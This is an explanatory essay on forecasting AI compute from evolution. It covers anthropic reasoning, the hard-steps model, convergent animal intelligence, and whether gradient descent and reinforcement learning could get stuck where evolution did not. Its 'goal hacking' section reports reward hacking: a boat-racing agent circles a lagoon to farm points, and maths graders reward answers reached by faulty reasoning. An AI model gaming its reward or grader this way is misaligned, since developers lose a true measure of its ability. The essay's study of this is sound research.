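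Everyone who asks which scenario is true lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. The physicist Brandon Carter made the same point about the origin of life in 1983, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets it out using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Whether life starts easily or almost never, the people considering the question are certain to find it on their own planet:

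P(life here | easy) = P(life here | hard) = 1

Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses can't favour either. Someone who gave the easy hypothesis a 50 percent chance before thinking about their own existence should still give it 50 percent afterwards.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that this reasoning runs into the "problem of old evidence", a puzzle about how facts we already know can support a theory. The proposed solution is to ask how likely the evidence was before it occurred. Suppose intelligence arises on half of planets with life if it is easy, and on one in a million if it is hard. Before evolution began on Earth, the chance of intelligence arising here was then either one in two or one in a million, so its appearance favours the easy hypothesis by 500,000 to one.

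That calculation would be correct if someone had chosen Earth at random and then watched what happened, but nobody did. In the hard scenario, the few civilisations that exist would all make the same calculation and get the wrong answer. Far more civilisations would get the right answer in the easy scenario, but whether that should count depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

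### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if tails, each in a separate numbered room. A person who knows this learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the set of observers they count themselves among. Before seeing the room number, the person has no reason to favour heads or tails. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds become 100 to 1 for heads, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails.

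The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses under which many observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before seeing the room number the person should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect.

| Assumption | Chance of heads before seeing the number | Chance of heads afterwards |
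|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101, about 99 percent |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101, about 1 percent | 1/2 |

Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change the probability that evolution was extremely lucky, because in either scenario all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, a person who started with even odds should now favour the easy scenario by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because it contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion (10²⁴) to 1, the odds would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 in favour of the easy scenario.

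SIA seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence usually taking billions of years to appear and sometimes failing to appear at all. We live on a planet where it took about 4.5 billion years, and we see no sign of aliens. Fewer civilisations would observe those two things if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. An intermediate difficulty is compatible with evolution having needed a luck factor of several orders of magnitude, but not one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

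Many people are suspicious of SIA because it draws such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to an infinite universe full of observers like themselves should become certain of it. Defenders of SIA can accept that result, but it is a poor basis for a forecast about machines. The matter has not been settled since 2012, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) re-examines it for the case of life on other planets. A cautious optimist should therefore look for evidence that also counts under SSA.

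### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Such evidence exists because the selection effect guarantees only that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once, among our ancestors or in something they depended on. It doesn't guarantee that any step happened twice, or that abilities we never needed, such as echolocation, evolved at all. If echolocation evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, just as a low room number favours heads.

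Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore informative about intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

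Each case rules out a way in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Learning and tool use appeared several times from a wormlike starting point, so it is very hard to argue that getting from the first nervous systems to the level of a crow took extreme luck, such as a one-in-a-trillion accident among our own ancestors.

The bird brain is especially useful for this argument because it is built so differently from the primate brain. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, notes that it is the only other living brain architecture to reach a similar number of neurons. Birds must be light enough to fly, so their neurons are packed tightly. *Neurons And Intelligence* gives densities of up to 200,000 neurons per milligram of brain in birds, 25,000 in humans and 7,000 in elephants. A small crow can have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey.

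Work published in 2025 strengthened the case that birds and mammals evolved their advanced brain circuits separately. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared chick, gecko and mouse embryos. Birds and mammals process sensory information in similar circuits, but the neurons in those circuits form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain in the two groups. If the circuits did evolve separately, then a good design for sensory processing evolved more than once. This is weaker evidence about abstract reasoning, which may depend on other circuits.

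The intelligence of these animals might also be a kind that can't develop much further, like the skill of a chess program. If so, the fact that it evolved easily would reveal little about human-level intelligence.

Another possibility is that all these animals inherited the same lucky trait. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, and biologists often cite them as an example of a trait that evolves easily. But all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and their development depends on shared control genes such as PAX6, which were already present in the last common ancestor. The wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses could similarly have had some obscure feature that almost never evolves but later made large brains possible. Neurons are a less obscure candidate, since Shulman and Bostrom describe nervous systems as having evolved only once.

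The animals also share a planet, so a single event could have affected the evolution of all of them. A commenter on LessWrong pointed to old fossil estimates in which relative brain size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after the mass extinction that ended it. If the extinction made room for intelligent animals, the intelligence of crows and elephants depended on the same accident as ours, and they don't count as independent successes. The estimates did not include octopuses, whose soft bodies leave few fossils.

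In lecture slides, Shulman narrows the possibilities under SSA to three. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. Reaching it from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus may be a hard step. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we see because no other kind leads to observers. Evidence from the animals alone can't show which is true.

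### A larger primate brain

Whether there was a hard step just below human level depends partly on what changed as the human brain evolved. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that it was mostly size. In most groups of animals, larger brains have more thinly spread neurons, so doubling a brain's size less than doubles its number of neurons. In primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain size. The human brain has about as many neurons as this rule predicts for a primate brain of its size, which suggests that evolution enlarged an existing design instead of producing a new one.

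Enlarging a standard brain is the closest biological parallel to scaling a neural network. If that was enough to get from ape to human intelligence, the last stage of evolution didn't require an improbable invention, and its success is some reason to expect more from larger networks of an existing type. Cannell made this argument when he left out a separate head-start factor.

Birds also escaped the usual rule, by a different route, so the primates' escape wasn't a unique accident. This weakens the objection that evolution was lucky to find the primate rule, without which our ancestors would have gained much less from bigger brains. The usual rule also has no equivalent in computing, because an engineer who doubles the size of a network gets twice as many units.

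The argument from neuron counts has other gaps. Two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired differently, and a modest change in wiring might have been essential for language. The proportional rule also doesn't explain why a brain that uses so much energy evolved in our lineage and not in others. If the reason was an unusual way of life, that supports the hard paths hypothesis but doesn't change the luck factor.

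### What the timing reveals

Carter looked for evidence in the timing of human evolution. Life has existed on Earth for about four billion years, and the warming Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter asked how long evolution would typically take to produce a scientific civilisation if nothing cut it short. Nobody could calculate this, but he saw no reason why a biological process should take about as long as a star takes to age, so the typical time was probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period.

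If intelligent life typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, civilisations would usually appear while their planets were young, and ours did not. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer. Intelligent life then never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it evolves by luck, often late in the habitable period. This argument favours a large luck factor even though it uses SSA-style reasoning, under which our existence alone favours neither side.

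Carter attributed the difficulty to a small number of hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable period. Robin Hanson illustrates how such steps look in hindsight with the example of someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks' expected opening times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most people fail, and we hear only from those who succeed. In one success the times, sorted from shortest to longest, were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours.

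We can recognise the two easy locks because they took about as long as expected. The three hard ones look alike, although one is 100 times as hard as another. Even a lock that usually takes a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs, because any run in which it took longer would have failed. We therefore can't tell from the fossil record whether a hard step typically takes ten billion years or 10¹⁰⁰ years.

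The timing of intelligence's evolution on Earth can limit how many hard steps there were. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the time left after the last hard step is on average about as long as the gap between steps. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so if 80 percent of the habitable period has passed, the share of these planets that would have finished this early is 0.8ⁿ.

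| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent |
| 5 | 33 percent |
| 7 | 21 percent |
| 20 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

A history with hundreds of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely, because we would then expect to have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. This counts strongly against one of the worst possibilities for engineers, that every small advance in intelligence required its own lucky accident.

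Shulman and Bostrom also apply the method to our recent ancestors, and infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. If there were five hard steps in the past 4.5 billion years and the last produced us, the other four could have occurred at almost any time in that period. The chance that any of those four occurred in the last six million years is then about 4 × 6 / 4,500, or 0.5 percent.

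*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests a stronger conclusion, that the change from apes to humans was too quick to have been a hard step. This depends on which animals could have taken the step. If only apes could, it happened within about ten million years of the first suitable animal. If there were five hard steps, the probability of such a short gap between the last two is around 1 percent. But if any animal with a complex brain could have taken it, the step took hundreds of millions of years, which is normal for a hard step. We don't know which is true, so the timing doesn't rule out one hard step at the end.

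One kind of bad luck wouldn't show up in the timing of evolution. Suppose nervous systems usually evolve early, but most are of a type that can't grow into a large brain, and whichever type comes first occupies all the available niches. Intelligence could then be extremely rare because most planets would be stuck for good, yet the successful ones would show no delay.

### The case against hard steps

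Carter's argument has a weak point in the assumption that nothing outside biology delayed us. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which appeared in the journal Science Advances in February 2025, argued that Earth itself may have caused the delay. They began with the five most popular candidates for hard steps:

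- the origin of life
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- complex cells with a nucleus
- animals with many cells
- *Homo sapiens*

At first sight, these events fit Carter's model well. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three.

But an event can be unique, or seem so, without being improbable. One reason is that evidence of similar events can disappear. More than a billion years ago, a cell captured a photosynthetic bacterium, and its descendants now include over 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if the group had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would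 have learned that the event happened twice.

The first organisms to evolve a trait can also prevent others from evolving it later, by filling the available niche or changing the planet so much that the original conditions no longer exist. Human intelligence could be an example. It may have been developing in several related species until our ancestors drove the others to extinction, though researchers still debate whether they caused those extinctions.

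Mills and colleagues attribute the dates to changes in the environment, especially in oxygen. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 to 59 percent of its present level, and the atmosphere has stayed above that threshold only for about the last 400 million years. Earth has therefore been habitable for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history, whereas Carter assumed it was habitable throughout. If humans appeared soon after Earth became habitable for them, their late arrival is not evidence that evolution was lucky.

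Counting from when oxygen reached that level changes the estimated number of hard steps. About 0.4 billion years have passed since then and perhaps one billion remain, so about 29 percent of the window has passed. The share of successful planets that would finish this early is 29 percent with one hard step after that date, 8 percent with two and 0.2 percent with five. The timing is also consistent with no hard steps after that date, especially if brains take a few hundred million years to develop by ordinary selection.

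Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model and present theirs as an alternative that astronomers can test with telescopes. If the early steps are easy, many Earth-like planets should show chemical signs of life. Their explanation also depends on the rise of oxygen having been fairly predictable. If most planets never build up enough oxygen, there are still hard steps, but they are geological.

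Later work has divided over the proposal. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which models the spread of civilisations through space, counts Mills and colleagues' criticism against a more elaborate model from 2021. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reviews their alternative but still looks for bottlenecks, focusing on the genetic code and symbolic language. Those are close to Carter's original pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* describes that breakthrough as the appearance of human abilities such as language.

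The reassessment weakens the argument that we must have been lucky because we arrived late, but it can't show that we weren't lucky, because it leaves the selection effect unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered built-in delays, including the wait for oxygen, and found that they tighten the limit on the number of hard steps. This part of the evidence helps the optimist most, because it makes a long series of lucky accidents less likely whichever explanation of the timing is right.

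### The size of the luck factor

The researcher John Schulman objected to correcting the anchor for luck by multiplying it by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in the time it has. This correction treats each planet as a separate attempt, but he argued that running many short searches and picking the winner achieves much less than running one search for longer. When several hard steps have to happen in order, a longer search builds on the steps already completed, while each new planet starts again.

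Ege Erdil used this objection to estimate the correction. Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand through space until they meet one another, implies that they begin about a billion light years apart. A region that size contains around 10²⁰ planets, so the chance of success per planet is about 10⁻²⁰. With *N* hard steps, the chance rises with the *N*th power of the time available. To bring it close to even odds, evolution would have to run for longer by a factor of roughly

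*L* = 10²⁰ᐟᴺ

| Number of hard steps | Luck factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | about 5 million |
| 6 | about 2,000 |
| 10 | 100 |

Erdil used ten steps, which gives a factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of three to 12. They report that Erdil concluded the correction is no more than six orders of magnitude. A correction of that size corresponds to a little over three steps and would raise the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

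The other end of the range is no correction at all. This assumes that everything important for general intelligence developed in the last ten million years and that hard steps are spread evenly through Earth's history. The most recent hard step would then have been around 300 million years ago, long before that development began. Both assumptions are doubtful. The intelligence of crows and octopuses suggests that much of what matters is far older than ten million years, and the most recent hard step could have been the evolution of human intelligence.

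The upper figure isn't a reliable limit either. The formula assumes that the hard steps are about equally hard, but Hanson's locks show that we can't tell this from their dates. Five of six steps might each have a one in ten chance and the other a chance of 10⁻¹⁵. That step would make the luck factor 10¹⁵ if it came after the first neurons, but it wouldn't affect the anchor if it came before them, because the anchor only counts computation since neurons appeared. The luck factor therefore depends more on when the hardest step happened than on how many hard steps there were.

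The estimate also depends on Hanson's figure for how far apart civilisations are. In an infinite universe, intelligence could evolve somewhere no matter how unlikely it was, so only evidence about other civilisations or about evolution itself can limit how unlikely it was.

The MTAIR model is ambiguous about whether to count planets or time. It describes the factor as the expected time for evolution divided by the time it actually took, but suggests estimating it from the number of planets that reach something like a jellyfish for each one that produces a technological species. The two methods roughly agree if there is one hard step after the jellyfish. If there are two, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, counting planets gives a factor of at least a million, while letting evolution continue on one planet gives a factor of only a few thousand. Time is the better measure for engineers because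 they can save their progress.

Evolution could also have been unlucky. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggested a 10 percent chance that the anchor should be ten times higher and the same chance that it should be ten times lower. The reply was that severe bad luck is hard to reconcile with the absence of visible aliens. Unless something stops civilisations later on, they must rarely arise, so evolution on Earth must have been lucky at some point.

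A reader of the MTAIR post gave a different reason to lower the estimate. Earth might have produced several species with human-level intelligence, but only ours built a civilisation. The others might have lacked hands, lived alone or lived in the sea, where they couldn't make fire, and died out without leaving anything we would recognise. If so, evolution produced human-level intelligence more often than we think, and each success took less computation.

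Eth thought this very unlikely. Dexterity, long lives, social groups and culture all make intelligence more valuable, and intelligence makes each of them more valuable, so these traits probably evolve together. The greatest intelligence among birds and mammals also seems to have risen gradually over the past 100 million years, which leaves no obvious time for an earlier peak. The effect would be small in any case, because reducing the estimate by one order of magnitude would take ten or more such species that were not closely related. Such species could also share an ancestor that had already passed a hard step.

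Mills and colleagues are more open to lost civilisations, since traces of an industrial society from hundreds of millions of years ago might be missing or hard to recognise. But missing evidence only leaves the possibility open, and Eth calculates that one or two earlier industrial species would hardly change the forecast.

### Which luck engineers would have to repeat

Eth did agree with the reader that engineers could avoid some of the bottlenecks that evolution faced on Earth. For example, the planet could have frozen or overheated, and its climate may have stayed stable for several hundred million years by chance. Anyone who simulates evolution can keep the temperature steady.

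Luck in Earth's environment counts towards the hard paths hypothesis and does not raise the MTAIR model's luck factor above one. Suppose one planet in a million has the right conditions, and intelligence evolves reliably on those planets. Engineers who reproduce the conditions need to simulate only one planet. A luck factor of 10⁶ would include the computation for a million planets, which would count the difficulty of finding the right conditions a second time.

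The rule works well when engineers know what made the environment special. If they don't, they may have to try many environments, and that search adds difficulty much as a luck factor would. A steady temperature is easy to think of, but a particular combination of predators, food and social life may not be. The user then has to choose one place in the model to count this difficulty.

| Possible piece of luck | Would engineers need to repeat it? |
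|---|---|
| Origin of life or complex cells | No, since computers don't need living cells |
| Stable climate, oxygen or a well-timed extinction | No, if they can supply the same conditions directly |
| A kind of neuron or brain plan that can grow | Only if artificial networks lack its useful properties |
| A last change that made human thought possible | Yes, unless they can copy it or get its results another way |

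The third row is the hardest to judge. Artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones, and real ones might contain something subtle that matters. But people designed artificial networks after studying brains, and the networks now learn language, images and games, so they have at least part of what early neurons offered.

Language is the most plausible candidate for the last row, and it shows how evolution can need a piece of luck that a training run doesn't. If symbolic language almost never evolves, a simulation that starts with worms will almost never produce it, and the luck factor for artificial evolution could be enormous. A network that trains on human text doesn't need that luck, though it still has to learn whatever mental abilities allowed people to invent and use language.

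## Whether deep learning gets stuck where evolution did not

Even if evolution needed no extraordinary luck, it may have been better than gradient descent at finding intelligence. The method factor, *M*, puts a number on this possibility:

*M* = (computation deep learning needs) / (computation evolution needs when engineers run it)

Both methods search for HLMI in an environment that suits it, so the ratio depends only on how they search. An obstacle that would slow both methods equally, such as poor data, doesn't change the ratio.

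In the MTAIR model, one reason to expect a low value is that statistical learning is generally more efficient than evolution. The value may be high if statistical learning gets stuck in a local minimum or learns to score well in a way that doesn't lead to further progress.

### What a gradient provides

Natural selection provides very little information per generation. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates yields at most log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits, and it doesn't show which of the winner's mutations helped. By contrast, a gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and calculating it takes only about three times as much computation as running the network on the same examples.

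Suppose a network has a million parameters, and each step is small enough that the slope stays roughly constant. In a space with *n* dimensions, a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/√*n* as much as a gradient step of the same length, which is a thousandth as much for this network. Half of the random steps make the loss worse. The best of 1,000 random steps lowers the loss by about 3.2 times the typical change.

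| | Gradient descent | Best of 1,000 mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per step | 1 | 0.0032 |
| Cost per step, in runs of the network | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cost of an improvement of 1 | 3 | about 310,000 |

Selection needs about 100,000 times as much computation in this example, which corresponds to an *M* of 10⁻⁵. For a network with a billion parameters, the ratio would be over three million. Smaller generations waste less computation, and keeping the better of two mutants would reduce the ratio for the smaller network to about 1,200.

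These figures probably exaggerate gradient descent's advantage, because the two methods were searching for different things. Evolution searched for genomes that build a brain able to learn, and the animal's own learning then set the strengths of the connections, which is the job gradient descent does in a neural network.

Gradient descent's advantage over evolution also depends on how much information the feedback provides. A network that predicts text gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail grade, an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit. The gradient still adjusts every parameter, but the adjustment is based on hardly more information than natural selection uses.

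### Hollows and plains

Many researchers in the 1990s and 2000s expected large networks to get stuck in poor local minima, and preferred methods whose loss landscape had a single valley. Later work suggested this was a minor problem. If the loss at a flat point curved up or down in each of 100 directions independently and with equal probability, the chance that it curved up in all of them, making the point a local minimum, would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The directions in a real network aren't independent, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that most flat points with a high loss are saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. Researchers later found that separately trained networks usually reach a similar loss, and that paths of low loss often connect their solutions.

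This shows that large networks can reliably find a good solution to their training task, but not that they can find every solution. Training can also stall where the loss is flat and no small change to the network's weights affects it.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a case like this. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots, into a small programming language that no model had seen. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters tried each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and never wrote a fully correct program. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt scored zero.

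They then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. Its scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. When they used partial credit only as a warm-up and then went back to pass/fail grading, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose sharply, until the model could solve the whole set of test puzzles.

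The 12,800 failures at the start mean that the probability of success was probably below about 1 in 4,000, but it could still have been above zero. If it was one in a million, ordinary training, with 768 attempts per step, would have produced one success about every 1,300 steps, which is too few to learn much from. Partial credit made successes common enough for training to work.

This worked because Sun and colleagues could recognise partial progress. A program that passes six tests out of ten is probably closer to correct than one that passes two. Nobody has a similar test for a half-formed scientific theory, so developers might not know how to help a model that is stuck on one.

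### High scores that lead nowhere

In goal hacking, a system gets a high score without acquiring the ability its developers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

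This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It is a more serious problem for scaling than local minima are, because a better optimiser can escape local minima but will discover circling in the lagoon sooner, and more training then makes the agent better at circling.

Training on language has the same weakness when the grader checks less than the developers care about. In mathematics, graders usually check only the final answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model sometimes got right. On school mathematics problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning had at least one valid solution for 23 of 25 problems, and the same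 model before this training had one for 24 of 25. On a harder competition, the trained model had valid reasoning for four of six problems. So the grader did reward some bad reasoning, but these numbers are too small to show that training made the problem worse.

Evolution has a version of goal hacking, because animals can reproduce without intelligence. Myxozoans, parasites related to jellyfish, have lost their nervous systems and are thriving. Evolution still reached human intelligence because it had millions of other lineages, and because predators, prey and rivals keep adapting, so many tricks stop working. Developers can also run many experiments and fix a grader after a model exploits it, provided they notice. Goal hacking would raise *M* most in work where the grader scores a clever fake as highly as the real thing.

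### The two skulls

Another worry is that gradient descent reaches the right behaviour but organises it badly inside the network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. The site then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons and connections.

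Picbreeder is an example of open-ended search, which keeps whatever seems new or interesting instead of working towards a fixed target. A user breeding an image of an egg could switch to teapots if one appeared. Supporters argue that the stepping stones to a remarkable result often look nothing like it, so a search that rewards only resemblance to the goal will discard them.

One of the pictures that visitors bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same structure, starting from random parameters, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the picture became symmetrical in the early layers and shared most of their circuitry. The trained network was a patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in its final layer.

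Kumar and colleagues also varied one parameter at a time. In the evolved network, some of these changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They describe the trained network's structure as fractured, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated features affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same flaw, which would make it harder for them to generalise, create and learn new things. For example, GPT-3's ability to add up a list of objects depended on what the objects were.

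If this is right, a language model could be excellent at its training task and still be a poor foundation for further learning. That would raise *M*, but the skulls are weak evidence for it. The domain is tiny, and the trained network had to draw only one picture, so it gained nothing from representing the skull's symmetry. A network that had to draw thousands of faces would benefit more from representing symmetry once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural signs of the problem become fainter in larger models, though they argue that it could persist inside those models.

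The experiment also doesn't isolate the difference between evolution and gradient descent, because people who knew what a face looks like chose the parents, and the evolved network grew gradually from simpler ones. Kumar and colleagues think that evolution aimed at a single fixed target would probably produce the same disorder, and that a version of gradient descent that searched for novelty might avoid it. The MTAIR model compares deep learning with evolution that engineers run to produce intelligence, which also has a fixed target. If fixed targets cause the disorder, they impair both methods, so *M* hardly changes. The speedup factor would shrink instead, because selecting directly for intelligence would work less well than engineers hope.

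The skull is also an example of a solution that gradient descent couldn't reach. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the picture using the irregular network that evolution had grown, although that network could draw it. It succeeded only after Kumar and colleagues converted the network into a standard layered one with many more connections. This fits the general finding that extra connections help gradient descent avoid getting stuck.

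### Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

A language model that has learned only to predict text is called a base model. If reinforcement learning merely makes it more reliable at what it can already do, then its abilities have a ceiling set by the text, and more practice won't raise it. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

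pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems on a given attempt. After training, it solves one of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

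Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the practice problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers got similar results with all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried.

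The base model also already assigned high probability to the trained models' answers, though this check used only two problems. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions extended what a model could solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer 14-billion-parameter model, whose single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points while its success rate over 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

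Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria result is the strongest counterexample, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving the whole set of puzzles. The language was new, so the model can't have been recalling solutions from its training text. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, since the puzzles were all of one type and had detailed automatic tests. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models did well on harder versions and combinations of familiar problems but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of idea.

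Tool use may also matter. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. Training on expert demonstrations for the same practice questions reduced the number to 73.

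The gain from 77 to 81 came from five newly solved questions and one lost. If training had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a result at least this good would happen about 11 percent of the time. Simpler questions, with two unrelated searches, also produced five gains and one loss. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a combined result at least this good is about 2 percent, which is reasonable evidence for a small improvement. Zhai and colleagues attribute it to a shift towards strategies the base model already had, which is close to Yue and colleagues' account of what training does.

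Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the practice problems are. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which the researchers used artificial problems and controlled all of the model's training data. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only if its earlier training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what it could reliably solve.

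Models can also learn to combine familiar steps into longer solutions. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of joined problems reached 69 percent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied models playing a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as new forms of calculation, although some lopsided forms stayed difficult.

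Developers can use these findings to choose what a model practises next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model some help from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new skill reliable. This raised pass@256 above the base model's in three model families. But the teacher supplied some of the new ideas, so the result doesn't show that a model could do the same alone.

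Together these studies make a fixed ceiling unlikely. Reinforcement learning has extended models' abilities when it could proceed through a series of achievable steps, while the standard recipe applied to familiar mathematics mostly made models more reliable. A sceptic can still argue that HLMI needs ideas that no such series leads to.

### Learning after training

People keep learning for decades, but developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and argues that humans are still better at it than AI.

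Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. He imagines one network learning to play an Atari game by trial and error, improving from random moves to expert play over a million steps. A second network watches the whole process and learns to predict the moves. Its developers then freeze its parameters and let it play. Byrnes expects it to copy skills it has seen, but not to keep improving as the first network would. The first network improved by changing its parameters, and the second would have to simulate all those changes without changing its own.

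Language models can also use information in their context, the text available to them when they answer. Byrnes thinks this works for facts but not for new ways of thinking. As a test, he suggests removing linear algebra and everything based on it from a model's training data, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context. Almost every sentence in the book would explain one unfamiliar concept in terms of another. A student's brain would change over weeks of study until the sentences made sense, but the model would have to make sense of them from scratch for every word it wrote, using a fixed number of layers. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that went beyond the book.

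A commenter replied that the model could write explanations, read them back and build on them, so its number of layers doesn't limit the length of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach it to write notes that it understands. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. Nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement depends on intuitions about how much a fixed network can do with written notes. Another commenter pointed to a network that seemed to have learned, through imitation, how to learn, but later conceded that a key graph didn't show it beating the best play it had seen.

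Even if Byrnes is right, his argument is about frozen networks that learned by imitation. Two of his own examples of real continual learning, the Atari player and AlphaZero, are deep neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Developers could let a language model's parameters keep changing too, but it is difficult to decide what the model should learn from each day's work and to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. Byrnes doubts that changes to later training can solve these problems, but he says his post doesn't argue that point, or that language models can't reach superintelligence.

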